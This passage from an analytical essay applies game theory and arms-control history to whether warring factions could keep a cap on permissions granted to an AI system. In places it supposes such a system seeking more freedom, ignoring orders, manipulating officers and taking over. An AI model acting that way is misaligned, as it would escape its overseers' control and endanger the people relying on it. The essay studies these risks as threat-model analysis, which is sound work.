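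In both the cartel's condition and the formula for d*, the threshold is the gain from unpunished cheating divided by the difference between unpunished and punished cheating. This is (1 − 1/2)/(1 − 0), or one half, for the two firms and (0.56 − 0.50)/(0.56 − 0.35), or 29 per cent, for the evenly matched faction. A firm that cheats will face a price war in the next period, and the delay makes that punishment count for a little less, whereas a faction will be punished only if its rival notices the cheating before the war is over.

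If A's concession wins the war, B has no later chance to retaliate. Greater patience would not make A keep the cap either. Suppose the victor gets the same benefit every year after the war. A has a 50 per cent chance of getting those benefits if it keeps the cap and a 56 per cent chance if it defects unseen, so it prefers to defect however much it values the future.

Retaliation can still work against concessions that are too small to decide the war. If A lets the system reorder fuel without approval, B can do the same a month later and will have lost little in the meantime. Factions could probably enforce limits on many minor permissions this way, but not a limit on one that would give either side victory. Ivaldi and colleagues add that retaliation deters cheating only if the firms would still want to carry it out afterwards. For the factions, this again requires a combined takeover risk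 below 72 per cent.

In some conflicts, caring more about the future makes matters worse. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, model a conflict over time in which the parties waste more when they value the future more, start with more resources, can increase those resources faster, or when conflict is more effective. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, explain why rational parties might fight even though settling is better in the short run. The rewards of war compound if doing better than an opponent today also means doing better tomorrow.

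In another invented example, two factions split an income of 1 a year equally and each spends 0.1 on arms to hold the other off, leaving each with 0.4. If they fight, each can expect only 0.2 this year, but the winner then keeps the whole income every year and needs no arms, so each can expect an average of 0.5 a year from then on. Fighting therefore costs each faction 0.2 this year and brings in 0.1 more in every later year. This pays if the discount factor is above two-thirds, so the factions fight if they are patient enough and otherwise settle.

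Laboratory experiments have found that rivals can become either more cooperative or more likely to fight when the future matters more. In Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas that could end at random after any round, and they behaved less opportunistically when the game was likely to continue. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, predicted that open conflict would become more likely as the future mattered more, and their experiment confirmed this. Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cannot eliminate each other, whereas an earlier working paper by McBride and Skaperdas traces war to the pursuit of a future supremacy that only victory brings. Laboratory players risk far less than a war cabinet does, but a decisive AI system would make a war much more like the conflict McBride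 and Skaperdas describe than like a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

AI could also raise two of the quantities on Skaperdas and Syropoulos's list, the growth of resources and the effectiveness of conflict. A faction that expected AI to multiply its wealth after the war would strongly want to be the sole victor. It would also lose more in a takeover, which is why patience leaves the running example unchanged. But if the faction cared about future wealth and did not take the takeover risk seriously, the expected wealth would lead it to defect.

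Staying ready to punish a defector takes resources. Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) models two states that choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. They can cooperate by limiting military competition, but only up to the point at which one of them would rather go to war. A state that arms to deter an attack gets less from the status quo, which makes war more attractive to it and forces its rival to arm more. Something similar could happen under a cap. Suppose each faction spends the equivalent of 0.05 on monitoring its rival and keeping a matching concession ready, and a defector stops spending it. Keeping the cap is then worth 0.45, and the detection probability needed to deter defection rises from 29 to 52 per cent, so the monitoring has to be considerably better just to offset the expense.

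### Promises that weaken as power shifts

A faction could try to make its promise more believable by arranging to suffer a penalty for breaking it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines such arrangements as a way for the United States to assure its rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage in AI to threaten their survival, so that they would not attack first to prevent it. The paper does not discuss concessions to an AI system, but the two main difficulties it identifies also apply to a cap.

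Patell and Guest call the first problem the power shift problem. A penalty that restrains a country today may not restrain it after AI has made the country much stronger. Losing a huge sum may look trivial to a government whose economy has since multiplied, and a state that dominates all others has less reason to care what they think of it. In their model, a public promise restrains an aggressive government only if the government would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from dominance. They doubt that damage to reputation alone could ever be that large a loss, partly because voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign enemy. Voters would presumably be even more forgiving during a war.

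Spending money in advance to prove good faith fails for another reason. An aggressive government gains more from avoiding an early attack than a restrained one does, so it will pay just as readily. Once it has paid, its incentives are the same as before. By the same reasoning, a faction that scrapped some of its computers to show that it meant to keep the cap would prove very little.

The type shift problem is that a government's intentions can change, either because it falls or because the people in it change their minds as dominance comes within reach. Patell and Guest calculate that a rival refrains from attacking only if the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive is no greater than the harm from a preventive war divided by the harm the rival fears from that aggression. If the feared harm is ten times as bad as the war, the chance must be 10 per cent or less. A cap between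 armies would have to survive the replacement of a cautious commander by a desperate one, and the other side might hear of the change too late.

In the running example, a cap that both factions sincerely accepted could fail a year later simply because the AI system had become more useful. If the system improves until its help gives a lone defector a 95 per cent chance of victory, the probability of detection needed to deter defection rises from 29 to 52 per cent. The system might also try to shift these figures itself.

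Patell and Guest are more hopeful about deposits. A country could keep many of its AI chips in a jurisdiction it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the country broke the agreement. An evenly matched faction gains 0.06 from an undetected defection and a losing one gains 0.12, so a deposit worth slightly more than the gain would deter either faction if it was certain to lose the deposit by defecting. But a victorious army may take its deposit back. Patell and Guest suggest that the holder could destroy the deposit as soon as it noticed a breach, and that the deposit could consist of things that AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

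They also point out that a promise need not last forever if the strategic situation will change, and that rivals may need only partial reassurance. Both points help the case for a cap, because it has to last only as long as the war, and a rival's doubts need only stay below the level at which it would defect.

### A stability model for AI agreements

The closest published model is in an appendix to Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). They propose sealing a security processor into the same tamper-proof case as an AI chip, so that countries could prove to one another how they were using their chips. They use the model to examine whether two powers would keep an agreement that this hardware let them verify.

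Living under the agreement is worth 1 to each power. Winning an AI race is worth more, and losing it is worth 0, as is a catastrophe. A power that secretly breaks the agreement starts a race. With probability P(doom) the race ends in catastrophe for both, and otherwise the first to defect wins with probability P(W | D). If U(W) is the value of winning, neither power gains by defecting when

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1.

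The catastrophes include misuse, war and loss of control over AI systems. Concessions to these systems are one way to lose control of them. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) warn in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that states and companies in a race may make their systems as autonomous as possible to reduce the need for human oversight.

Aarne and Petrie set the value of winning at 1.5 and the catastrophe risk at 0.1. Defecting is then worthwhile only if a power thinks its chance of winning the race is above 0.74, which is 1/(1.5 × 0.9). They think monitoring could detect a breach quickly enough to make a chance that high very unlikely. Their catastrophe risk is based partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. They double that figure because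 the survey allowed for the possibility that countries would coordinate. The 1.5 is a judgement about how much states want beyond what they already have, and the result depends heavily on it. With a value of 2 and the same risk, the threshold drops to 0.56.

The appendix contains an algebraic slip. Aarne and Petrie write that cooperation is stable whatever the defector's odds if P(doom) exceeds 1/U(W). The correct threshold is 1 − 1/U(W), because a defector that is certain to win the race gets U(W) × (1 − P(doom)), which is less than 1 only above that threshold. The two thresholds are equal only when U(W) is 2. When U(W) is 1.5, the correct threshold is 33 per cent and the printed one is 67 per cent, so the agreement is more stable than the printed condition implies. When U(W) is 4, the correct threshold is 75 per cent and the printed one is 25 per cent, so an agreement that meets the printed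 condition could be unstable. The slip does not affect the 0.74, which comes directly from the inequality.

The running example uses the same model with different figures. Under the cap, evenly matched factions each have a 50% chance of victory, so victory is worth twice as much as keeping the cap. Aarne and Petrie describe defection as extremely tempting at that ratio. For the losing faction, victory is worth more than three times as much as keeping the cap. States at peace can expect to keep most of what they have under an agreement, whereas factions at war can expect only a chance of winning. A cap between factions already at war is therefore harder to sustain than the agreement Aarne and Petrie have in mind, unless the takeover risk is also higher.

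In Aarne and Petrie's model, the power that is ahead in AI is the reluctant one, because it is more likely to win a race and the agreement gives both powers the same payoff of 1. If winning is worth 1.5, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning will still join when the catastrophe risk is above about 17 per cent, and the weaker power can offer it better terms. In a war, the side that is ahead on the battlefield already gets more from the cap. The worst case is a faction that is losing the war but would make the best use of the AI system. If its chance of victory were 30 per cent under the cap and 90 per cent as a lone defector, it would need to expect a 79 per cent chance of detection to keep the cap.

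They compare two kinds of agreement. In the first, the hardware only reports what each side is doing, and a side that learns of a breach can respond at once. In the second, the hardware blocks forbidden uses. This prevents most breaches, but if one side gets around the block, its rival is still blocked and cannot do the same. A cap that made concessions physically impossible would have the same drawback, since detection deters a breach only if the other side can match the concession in time. If the first kind of agreement breaks down, however, both sides can immediately turn all their computing power to forbidden uses.

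One of several simplifications Aarne and Petrie acknowledge is that their model leaves out states' probable preference for being conquered by people over being destroyed by AI. Including it could make defection somewhat more tempting in the model, because the loser of a race would keep something. In a war it has the opposite effect, as with the surrender terms, because a faction that keeps the cap can still be defeated. A milder defeat therefore makes keeping the cap more valuable too, while an AI takeover stays as bad as before.

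Their agreement also collapses as soon as either side detects any breach. Real breaches would range from refusing an inspection to openly using a forbidden system. After a minor breach, the side responsible could try to repair the agreement by accepting stricter inspections for a while, but it would still have to convince its rival that there was nothing else to find.

The last simplification concerns the size of a breach. In the model, a high enough catastrophe risk makes defection pointless even for a power that is sure to win. Aarne and Petrie call this unrealistic, because such a power could give up part of its lead to make its AI safer. A faction under a cap could make the same trade by breaching it with a smaller concession and keeping some of its monitors. Suppose this raises its chance of victory from 50 to only 65 per cent and carries a takeover risk of 10 per cent. If nobody notices,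 the faction gets 0.9 × 0.65, or about 0.59, compared with 0.56 from the full concession. Deterring the smaller breach requires a 63 per cent chance of detection, and a small concession is probably harder to detect than a large one.

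## What Cold War arms control shows about agreements between enemies

Enemies can share an interest in limiting how they fight, even while each hopes to defeat the other. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) uses this idea to define arms control as any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, limits its violence if it comes, or reduces the cost of preparing for it. By this definition, a cap on concessions to AI systems would be arms control even if it did nothing to end the war.

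Arms control agreements are uncommon. Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 since 1713, which is fewer than one a year worldwide and only slightly more than the number of wars between states. She counts only written agreements, so unwritten restraint is left out. Her total also includes agreements that victors imposed, such as the Treaty of Versailles, and treaties between countries with fairly good relations. The number between rivals at war with each other must be much smaller.

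### Why inspections can rule out an agreement

The usual explanation for why arms control is rare is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) find this incomplete, because a country that wanted to prove its honesty could let inspectors in. They built a model to explain why countries so often refuse.

In the model, country B might arm and country A wants to prevent it. In each round, A starts a war, starts an arms race, or offers B a share of what they are disputing. If B tries to arm, it pays k and has a probability λ of getting the new weapons in that round. If the attempt fails, A notices it with probability τ. If it succeeds, A finds out immediately, but by then B is stronger and can demand more.

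A deal rewards B for not arming. Without inspections, it can work only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

S is what the two countries save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and it is the most that A can offer B without ending up worse off. The left side is S multiplied by the chance that B loses it by cheating, either because the weapons appear or because A catches the attempt. W is what B would get once armed and V is what it would get after being caught, so the right side is the expected gain from cheating minus its cost. δ is again the discount factor.

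If A's spies and satellites make B transparent enough (a high enough τ), the two countries can agree without inspections. Otherwise B has to open its bases and factories to inspectors, who may also learn where a base is poorly defended or recruit agents there. A cannot credibly promise to ignore what they learn, so B will accept only limited openness. If A needs more than that to be confident that B is complying, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

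Without the trade-off, Coe and Vaynman's model always allows a deal, however much B would gain by cheating. B could accept inspections so thorough that A would detect any attempt, and both would save the cost of an arms race. But the proof assumes that weapons take many rounds to acquire, so A can react before B has got far. A faction could give an AI system new permissions in minutes, so its rival might react too late even with perfect monitoring. The main results still hold in an extension of the model where both countries can arm, as both factions could.

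The trade-off is also harsher in a war. In the model, what the inspectors learn hurts B only if A abandons the deal and attacks. Factions under a cap are already fighting, so each can immediately use what inspectors learn about the other.

In the running example, the losing faction had a 30 per cent chance of victory under the cap, and a 57 per cent chance of detection was needed to deter it from defecting. Suppose the enemy's spies alone have a 30 per cent chance of detecting a defection, and every 10 points that inspectors add to this lowers the losing faction's chance of victory by 2 points, whether or not it defects. A weaker faction is more tempted to defect, so the inspectors have to raise the chance of detection to 68 per cent rather than 57. The losing faction's chance of victory then falls to about 22 per cent, barely above the 21 per cent it would have if both sides made concessions.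 If every 10 points lowered its chance of victory by 3 points instead, that chance would fall to about 16 per cent, and the faction would do better to refuse the cap.

The severity of the trade-off depends on what the agreement limits and what else is kept nearby. The reactors and enrichment plants that make bomb material are large, few and slow. But turning the material into a bomb takes little space and can pass for ordinary explosives testing, so checking a ban on it would mean searching many military bases. Inspections also give away less in a country where civilian firms own the sites and newspapers already report most of what an inspector would see.

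Coe and Vaynman add that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a hidden weapon changes the balance more when the other side has none. This is a reason not to cap concessions to AI systems at zero. Such a cap is easy to recognise, but it may be among the hardest to monitor well enough.

### Iraq, battleships and missile launchers

Coe and Vaynman look for the trade-off in three settings whose arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The most recent is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, which the United States took as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

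Saddam Hussein also had reason to obstruct the inspectors for his own safety. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but inspecting them would have shown how he was guarded. The office in charge of concealing the weapons programmes also provided his bodyguards. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

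Coe and Vaynman conclude that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the United States would not have invaded in 2003. The recordings support the claim about inspections better than the claim about the invasion. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, so proof that he had no weapons might not have prevented the war.

In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers limited their large warships but not their armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so foreign spies could hardly miss it. Small excesses in tonnage could escape notice, but the British Admiralty thought they mattered little. The Washington and London naval treaties therefore needed no inspections, and they held down spending on large warships until the mid-1930s.

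Aircraft were different because a factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers. France wanted inspections, which had worked in Germany after 1919. Britain refused them because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it relied on other countries not knowing. Britain had promised to defend France against Germany, and inspections would have shown France how poorly equipped it was to keep that promise. The United States feared that inspections would teach Japan too much about the defences of the Philippines.

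Coe and Vaynman note in a footnote that a ban on all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, would have been easy to check from outside but would have done too much economic damage. Two factions could similarly ban AI systems altogether instead of limiting their permissions. That might be simpler to check, but both would lose the help that supervised systems already give them.

Cold War agreements followed the same pattern. Talks in 1964 on freezing the superpowers' missile forces failed, but similar talks produced the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, SALT I, in 1972. In between, both countries had acquired satellites that could count missile silos. Satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile, and SALT I did not limit them. Both countries then fitted several warheads to each missile, so their arsenals kept growing under the agreement.

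The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 included inspections. The missiles it banned travelled on mobile launchers and could move at night, out of sight of satellites. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then decided it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would have had access to American stealth technology. Negotiators later agreed on a narrower arrangement. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals had opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

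Earlier scholars blamed domestic politics for most failures of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks could block agreements only because each side refused inspections thorough enough to satisfy the other side's hawks. Their explanation fits the INF talks particularly well. The two sides settled most of the terms while they were still arguing about inspections, and agreed to the treaty once they found inspections both could tolerate.

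### When doubt about an enemy helps

The two sides also had to decide that an agreement was worth trying. In September 1987, Ronald Reagan's advisers met with him and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity and the scandal over his government's secret arms sales to Iran. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped produce the INF Treaty.

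She argues that political upheaval makes a rival harder to predict. A country that is 90 per cent sure its enemy will cheat won't sign anything. If a change of leadership lowers that to 50 per cent, an agreement becomes worth the risk, but only with intrusive monitoring. She calls this risking. The same kind of uncertainty has a milder effect on countries that already cooperate. They put their informal understanding in writing and begin to exchange some information, which she calls hedging.

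The running example gives the same result for risking. An evenly matched faction that thinks its rival is 90 per cent likely to defect would reject the cap whether the chance of detection was 50 or 80 per cent. A faction that thinks defection is 50 per cent likely would accept the cap if the chance of detection was 80 per cent, but not if it was 50.

Patell and Guest treated a change of government as a threat to promises, but it can therefore also give enemies who expect the worst of each other a chance to reach an agreement. If a coup or a lost battle brought new commanders to power, their enemy might be readier to discuss a cap than it had been for years, and would be right to insist on more inspections than usual.

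### Cheating on a ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no inspections. Satellites were little help in detecting violations, since a plant that grows germs for weapons can look like one that makes vaccines. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people.

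In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention but could not prove it. Reliable evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist at Biopreparat, part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

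The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, but this did not reassure the Soviet scientists. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too until he visited their former weapons sites in 1991. Rivals do not trust a country to keep a ban they cannot check. AI permissions are also hard to see from outside, so two factions could both be honouring a cap on them, and each could still defect because it was sure the other already had.

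The United States kept its ban on biological weapons despite suspecting that the Soviets were cheating, partly because American leaders thought the weapons had little military value. They could tolerate possible cheating without matching it. Neither warring faction could accept the same risk if its rival might secretly have gained the full help of an AI system able to decide the war.

### Rivals who kept power from others

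Most arms control limits what two rivals do to each other. A cap on concessions to an AI system would also deny something to a third party, the AI system itself. The closest parallel is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Its members give up the right to acquire nuclear weapons, except for the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China.

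Some scholars describe the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty as a grand bargain, in which countries gave up the bomb in return for help with nuclear energy and a promise of eventual disarmament. Others describe it as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman combine the two accounts in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). They argue that most countries complied willingly because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers, and that the superpowers could force the few holdouts to comply but could not have forced dozens.

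The superpowers also had to act together. If Washington had stopped its allies from building bombs while Moscow helped its own, the policy would have hurt Washington and helped Moscow. Coe and Vaynman call this "collusion" because the two governments reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and put the burden on other countries. Their evidence comes from records of the treaty negotiations and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when countries failed to join or comply. Both support the theory, and Coe and Vaynman conclude that the treaty has greatly reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, which earlier studies had doubted. The reactions are good evidence that the superpowers put pressure on countries, but less direct evidence of what those countries would have done without it.

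Coe and Vaynman write that until the 1960s, each superpower saw advantages in letting some of its allies have nuclear weapons. After France and China got the bomb and became harder to manage, both superpowers decided that arming allies was a mistake. A faction might reach a similar conclusion if an AI system to which it had made concessions began to ignore its orders. But the faction might not survive the first such case, whereas the superpowers could tolerate a nuclear-armed France and China.

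Historians have disputed this account. Leopoldo Nuti argues in Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, that Moscow worried mainly about West Germany, and that the superpowers cooperated because each could now destroy the other. He adds that they abandoned their restraint whenever something else mattered more. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the Soviet Union did not criticise it. West Germany had by then signed the treaty, and India was a useful counterweight to China. Elisabeth Roehrlich, another contributor, asks how the theory explains earlier cooperation, such as the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 and the partial test ban of 1963.

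If Nuti is right that rivals agree to deny power to others once neither can hope to win outright, a stalemate is probably when factions would be most open to limiting what they concede to AI systems. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the factions would first have to see for themselves that a system becomes less obedient when given more freedom.

Two superpowers may not have been the best enforcers of the Non-Proliferation Treaty either. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, in *A subtle call to greatness*, find that countries unwilling to join could evade pressure more easily when there were two superpowers than when the United States was the only one. *Durable institution under fire* gives the Cold War arrangement more credit, but warns that the treaty's success may be specific to that period. More than 30 countries have explored building nuclear weapons, and only nine have them today.

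### How India played its suppliers against each other

Gheorghe attributes these numbers to competition among sellers of nuclear technology. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), she divides countries into buyers, suppliers and "thwarters", the great powers that try to stop dangerous sales. A buyer with several possible suppliers can demand a lower price, better equipment and looser rules about its use. It doesn't even have to ask for rival offers, because each supplier knows the buyer could go elsewhere. Great powers can end this by forming a cartel with common rules, but this becomes harder as their rivalry intensifies.

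India skilfully used the competition among nuclear suppliers. In 1955, while the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay, the head of India's atomic programme, Homi Bhabha, accepted an invitation to Moscow. India left the Americans unsure whether he had made a deal there, then told them of the many benefits the Soviet Union could provide. It also encouraged Britain to compete with France, which got it a better reactor design. American companies later built India's first nuclear power stations and helped with a plant for extracting plutonium. India produced its first plutonium in 1964 and used a Canadian reactor and American extraction technology to make the material for its 1974 nuclear test.

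Neither superpower wanted India to have a bomb, but each wanted to be India's nuclear supplier, partly because it feared the other would not do enough to keep India from building one. A faction could reason the same way about an AI system and decide that if someone is going to give the system more freedom, it should be the side that will watch the system more carefully. If both factions reason this way, the system will get freedom that neither wanted to give it.

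In 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union began working together to create the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricted the sale of plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Gheorghe counts seven countries that had acquired nuclear weapons by 1974. Two more acquired them between 1975 and 1990, and one did after that. South Africa gave its weapons up.

The timing fits her theory, but three periods are a small sample, and other things changed between them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also fits the theory poorly, because the superpowers agreed on it in 1968, in the middle of what she classes as the period of intense rivalry. Still, if her theory is right, the prospects for an agreement between two factions at war are poor, because their rivalry is extremely intense.

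### Why the talks on arms sales failed

The superpowers had less success with conventional weapons. In December 1977 they began talks on limiting their sales of tanks, aircraft and missiles to other countries. President Jimmy Carter had already announced limits on American sales, but he could not keep them in place for long if other suppliers took the customers. European suppliers would not limit their sales unless the Soviet Union did.

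The negotiators made progress on general principles and then tried to apply them to particular regions. The Americans wanted to start with Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa. The Soviets also wanted to discuss West Asia, which included Iran, one of the largest buyers of American weapons, and East Asia, which included China, with which the United States was about to establish full diplomatic relations. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, refused to let the American delegation discuss those regions. The fourth round, held in Mexico City in December 1978, ended without agreement, and the talks never resumed.

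The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to stop the spread of nuclear weapons because each had come to see even an ally's bomb as a threat. Selling tanks to an ally usually helped the seller and hurt its rival, so each government mainly wanted to limit the other's sales. A cap on concessions to AI systems would have the same weakness if the warring factions saw an AI system's freedom as a military advantage with a small risk, because each would propose limits on the permissions that helped the other side most. They are more likely to agree if both believe that the system could turn on whoever frees it.

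### What changes when the rivals are at war

These cases involve superpowers that mostly fought through allies rather than directly, and that had years to negotiate, correct mistakes and respond to a breach. Two armies at war may have only days, and a general who proposes inspections may look like a traitor to his own side.

Warring factions would also lack an advantage that made the Non-Proliferation Treaty practical to enforce. Most countries accepted the treaty willingly, so the superpowers could concentrate on the few that did not. An AI system trying to gain more freedom has not accepted any limits, and the factions would have to restrain it every day while fighting each other.

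India's officials were skilful bargainers, but they could think no faster than the officials they dealt with. They needed years to build plants that spies might notice, and they could be in only one negotiation at a time. An AI system might study both factions' internal messages, hold thousands of conversations at once and find the officer most likely to accept an offer. The factions would have one advantage that the superpowers lacked, because the system might depend on machines that they control and could switch off, but this advantage shrinks with every concession they make.

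The war in Ukraine has shown that fighting can obstruct inspections even when the inspecting country is not a combatant. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed them to inspect each other's bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. In February 2023, after Ukrainian drones struck an airfield used by Russian strategic bombers, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He accused the West of helping with the strikes and called it absurd to let Americans inspect such bases. Russia said it would still keep to the warhead limit.

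In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The following January, a Quincy Institute brief reported that agreements limiting existing nuclear arsenals had ended with no replacements in sight. It described Russia and China as undermining the sanctions against nuclear proliferation that they had once supported. New START expired in February 2026 without a signed successor, so any further restraint on the two largest arsenals depended on what each government expected the other to do.

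## Tacit restraint in wartime

Enemies have sometimes kept to limits during a war without negotiating them. During the Korean War, the United States neither bombed China nor used nuclear weapons, and the other side did not attack American bases in Japan. Within those limits, both armies fought as hard as they could. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) explains how two enemies can settle on the same limit when they cannot discuss it.

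### Why "none" is easier to keep than "a little"

Two warring armies may both be willing to stop at any of several lines rather than keep fighting over which one to choose. Each would give up a few miles to end the fighting and knows the other would too, so neither has a reason to make a stand at any particular spot. Each has to guess where the other expects it to stop. Schelling argues that these guesses can meet only at a place that stands out, such as a river. An army that retreats to the river can stop there without seeming ready to retreat further, but an army that retreats a mile past it has no obvious place left to stop. Similarly, a negotiator who comes down from 60 per cent to 50 can hold firm, but one who comes down to 49 looks as if he will keep conceding.

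Schelling tried problems like this on small groups of people. In one, two players won a prize only if they named the same letter, but each preferred a different letter. One player knew both sets of prizes, while the other knew only his own. Most people settled on the letter the less informed player preferred, because it was the only one both could pick out. This put the better-informed player at a disadvantage. A limit on concessions to AI systems could likewise favour one faction and still be the only limit both could find.

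Schelling concludes that a tacit limit has to differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. American aid to the French in Indochina could stop at equipment because sending no soldiers is a clear signal. Sending a few would not have shown the other side how many more might follow. "No gas" is clear for the same reason, whereas "some gas" raises questions of how much, where and against whom. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), a blog post of extracts from Schelling's later book *Arms and Influence*, includes the same argument about nuclear weapons. If ten are acceptable, eleven can hardly be forbidden, and once one important bridge has been hit, a second target will seem almost as compelling.

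Both sides also have reason to keep a clear limit because, if it breaks, they may not find another in time to stop the war from widening. Either might therefore accept a limited defeat rather than break it. Schelling does not claim to know how often this works. His theory suggests where enemies might find a limit, but he thinks the examples of Korea and poison gas are better evidence that they can find one at all than his reasoning is.

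### Poison gas in the Second World War

Britain and Germany both held stocks of poison gas throughout the Second World War, but neither used it on European battlefields. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned its use, and all the European countries in the war had signed it. In the extracts that Isegoria reproduces, Schelling doubts that the signatures explain much of this restraint. In his view, the protocol gave the two sides a ready-made limit, which each kept because the other could retaliate with gas.

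In the Second World War, armies that could both retaliate with gas did not use it against each other, even when leaders wanted to. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, against armies that could not respond with gas of their own. Germany murdered Jews and other prisoners with gas in its extermination camps. In July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to study a gas attack on German cities. They advised against it, partly because Germany would retaliate. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its leaders had been warned that the Allies might have them too.

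Military doctrine also favoured restraint. German commanders planned to win by advancing quickly, and gas contaminates the ground that an attacker has to cross. Their army also relied heavily on horses, which are hard to protect from gas. Early in the war, neither Germany nor Britain had enough gas and protective equipment to expect a decisive result from using gas first, and Britain had little gas in 1940.

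Germany lost the war without using gas on the battlefield, although in the running example the losing side was the most likely to break a cap. By the time Germany was desperate, Allied bombers could have dropped far more gas on German cities than Germany could have dropped on Allied ones. Britain might have used gas earlier in the war. In 1940 its commanders planned to use it against German troops landing on English beaches, but the invasion never came.

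The limit on gas had two advantages that a cap on AI concessions would lack. Troops under a gas attack soon know about it, so a side that broke the limit could not expect to hide it for long. Each side also gave up little by not using gas, because it was unlikely to decide the war, whereas the AI system in the opening example could.

### The "white man's war" in South Africa

In the South African War of 1899–1902, Britain fought the Transvaal and the Orange Free State, republics founded by Afrikaans-speaking farmers known as Boers. The two sides tacitly agreed not to enlist Black Africans, who both held should not be armed. The comparison with a cap on concessions to AI systems concerns the two enemies' incentives, not the moral standing of the people they excluded. The pact served racial domination, and whether a cap would wrong an AI system is a separate question.

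Black Africans outnumbered white people in South Africa by about four million to one million. *The Myth of the White Man's War* (Mongalo, 1996) reports that officials on both sides feared armed Africans would pursue their own interests and might overthrow white rule. Both sides held back troops in case of an African rising. They also shared the racist belief that Africans were too uncivilised to fight in a war between white people.

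Britain and the Boers had no written agreement against arming Africans, and it was unclear whether they had agreed at all. In August 1901 the British Colonial Secretary, Joseph Chamberlain, remarked that people seemed to think Britain had "come to some sort of agreement" with the Boers. The understanding did not cover unarmed work, on which both armies depended. Warwick's *African Labour during the South African War, 1899-1902* lists Africans who served the British as messengers, ox-drivers, scouts and guards. Scouts and guards needed weapons if they met the enemy, so allowing Africans to do these jobs already led towards arming them.

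Not all Africans accepted the arrangement. Before the war reached Mafeking, a small British-held town near the Transvaal border, a magistrate assured the neighbouring Barolong people that white soldiers would do the fighting. The writer Sol Plaatje recorded that one chief, Motshegare, showed the magistrate an old bullet scar and said he would defend his wife and children until someone proved that white troops were impervious to bullets. Motshegare said he already had a rifle and wanted ammunition.

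### Mafeking

The Boers began besieging Mafeking on 13 October 1899. The town's commander, Colonel Robert Baden-Powell, had come to southern Africa that July to raise 1,000 men for patrols along the Transvaal border, according to Warwick's *Mafikeng and beyond* (1983). The National Army Museum's *Boer War* puts the defenders at 750 locally raised troops and 400 irregulars, against about 6,000 Boers. Baden-Powell also employed more than 600 Africans as cattle guards and armed Africans to help hold the town.

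On 29 October the Boer general Piet Cronjé wrote to Baden-Powell, whom he was besieging in Mafeking, to protest the arming of Africans. He called it an "enormous act of wickedness" and asked Baden-Powell to disarm them, even if that meant losing Mafeking, and to "act the part of a white man in a white man's war". Cronjé was appealing to a principle that the two men supposedly shared. Baden-Powell kept the Africans armed and held out until a relief force arrived the following May.

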